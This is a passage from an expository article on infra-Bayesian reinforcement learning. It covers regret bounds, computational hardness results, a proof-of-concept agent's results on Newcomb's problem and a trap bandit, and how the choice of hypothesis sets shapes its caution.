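They also describe which classes of models are learnable, in the sense that regret grows no faster than T raised to some power below 1. Learnability depends on how much reward an agent might have to give up while its actions reveal almost nothing about which model is true. If this amount shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of the information revealed, and estimation is feasible, the class is learnable. If it shrinks more slowly than every positive power, the class is not learnable.

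These bounds don't directly cover the encoding of Newcomb-like problems, because they require every set to be nonempty and every distribution to add up to 1, which rules out contradictions. They could apply if each whole policy were treated as one action, but then the number of policies would be a problem again.

### The cost of computing it

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether a fast algorithm can match its √T growth in the episodic case. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) partly answers this for linear bandits, giving a polynomial-time algorithm with regret of about √T. The result holds if the possible actions and the possible outcomes each fill a ball and the constraints are not close to merely touching the ball's surface. No learner can improve on √T here, because the problem includes ordinary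 linear bandits, which have the same limit.

A simpler algorithm in the same paper illustrates the principle. The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, containing the combinations of action and average outcome it considers possible. It chooses the action with the best worst case inside the ellipsoid, repeats that action for a block of n rounds, and averages the outcomes. The ellipsoid starts out too small, so these worst cases look better than they are, and the learner is optimistic about what it hasn't yet seen. If the average falls outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges it. Each enlargement multiplies the volume by at least a constant factor, so there can be only about log n enlargements.

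Regret is at most n + T/√n, ignoring constants and logarithms. The first term comes from the few blocks that led to an enlargement, and the second from the noise in the averages. For a million rounds, the best n is 10,000, which makes each term 10,000. The faster-learning algorithm would bring regret down to about 1,000. The learner doesn't have to discover the whole truth in either case, since it can ignore possibilities that nature never uses.

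Kosoy and Pathak also prove that several slight generalisations of their special case are NP-hard, so these are unlikely to have fast algorithms. This seriously limits a theory meant for agents that are smaller than their world. Ordinary robust learning has similar trouble, though. Many natural problems in supervised learning are easy under realizability and intractable without it.

### An infra-Bayesian agent in practice

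Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. It stores only the corners of each set, because the worst case always lies at a corner. When the set had only one member, the learner made the same choices as a Bayesian agent.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 1 and the opaque box holds 10 or nothing. If the agent takes one box with probability p and the predictor's accuracy is α, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). Raising p from 0 to 1 gains 10(2α − 1) on average from the opaque box and loses the 1 in the transparent box, so one-boxing is best if α is above 0.55. The agent chose the best policy at every accuracy tested. But it knew the payoffs and the accuracy from the start, so it had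 nothing to learn and no uncertainty that would make worst-case planning matter. It took one box because it compared whole policies, and a Bayesian agent that did the same would have made the same choice.

Their "trap bandit" does involve learning. One lever pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world may also be risky, in which case the better lever has a small chance of paying −1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no such probability and plans for whichever kind of world is worse.

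| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | infra-Bayesian | none | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 0.99 | greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 0.040 | 9.6 |
| 0.99 | greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.650 | 609.6 |
| 0.99 | Thompson sampling | 0.01 | 0.645 | 595.2 |
| 0.01 | infra-Bayesian | none | 0.000 | 39.6 |
| 0.01 | greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 |

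The figures fit runs of 100 pulls and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per pull of the dangerous lever. On those assumptions, each pull of the dangerous lever loses 9.6 on average compared with the other lever, so the median infra-Bayesian agent pulled it once. In a safe world, the worse lever loses 0.4 per pull, so a regret of 39.6 means the agent pulled it 99 times. The agent in effect searches for the lever that gives a reward less often and stays with it, because in the worst case the other lever is dangerous.

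The large gap in the third row is due more to the prior than to Bayesian reasoning. By the same figures, a Bayesian who knew which lever gave rewards more often would avoid it if the probability of a risky world were above 0.04. A prior of 0.05 would have made it cautious, even though the true share of risky worlds was 0.99. The infra-Bayesian agent has the advantage of needing no such prior, but as a result its median regret in mostly safe worlds is about a hundred times as high as the Bayesian's.

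The trap in this experiment is a rare, large loss, not an irreversible state. The agent can pull the other lever afterward and earn as much as before, so the experiment doesn't bear on the two-door problem. Regret also still grows linearly, as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge. In a safe world, the agent never pulls the better lever often enough to learn that it is safe, so its caution works like a self-confirming belief, and the agent loses 0.4 at every step.

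### Caution and the choice of sets

Appel and Kosoy answer the charge of excess caution by pointing out that an environment can satisfy several models at once. A learner with low regret on all of them must do about as well as the most favourable true model guarantees. Suppose a lever yields at least 0.3 on average according to one model and at least 0.7 according to another, and it actually always yields 0.8. Both models are true, so the learner must eventually earn at least about 0.7 per round, however low the first model's bound is.

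This reply works only if the agent has the more favourable model. In another of Aryal and colleagues' experiments, the agent knows only that lever 1 pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and lever 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and that these probabilities may change at every step. It pulls lever 2, which guarantees at least a 0.4 chance of a payout, and will never switch, even if lever 1 has paid more for years. Aryal and colleagues defend this as the right response to a possible adversary. An agent that also considered the model "lever 1 always pays with a probability of at least 0.6" could learn to pull lever 1, but it would risk some reward whenever it tested that model.

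The agent's decisions therefore depend on the choice of sets, much as a Bayesian's depend on the choice of prior. If the interval for lever 1 started at 0.45 instead of 0.3, the agent would pull lever 1. A set that is too narrow may exclude the truth, while one that allows everything always includes it but guarantees nothing. Kosoy proposes considering many partial descriptions of the world and using experience to select among them. The theory gives little guidance on which descriptions to start with, but the agent doesn't have to guess at what it cannot model.

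### When the other player isn't an enemy

Planning for the worst case suits two-player zero-sum games, where a perfect opponent would bring about the worst case. An infra-Bayesian agent gets the best reward it can guarantee against such an opponent. It also doesn't rely on a shared reflective oracle, an assumption Kosoy considers fragile.

In the prisoner's dilemma, low regret against the worst case guarantees an agent only the payoff of 1 that it can secure by defecting, not the 3 from mutual cooperation. To get that 1, the agent has to learn the rules of the game, but it doesn't have to learn anything about how the other player thinks. Pairs of Oesterheld and colleagues' inductive agents can do better.

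Kosoy has proposed a way for infra-Bayesian agents to do better in repeated games, provisionally called "infra-Bayesian haggling". Kosoy claims that the agents converge to outcomes in which no player could gain without another losing, which rules out mutual defection. When Kosoy announced the result, the full proof wasn't yet written, and the result relied on assumptions about the learning algorithm that Kosoy called plausible but not fully understood. The agents seem to reach agreement by trial and error, without learning to model each other.
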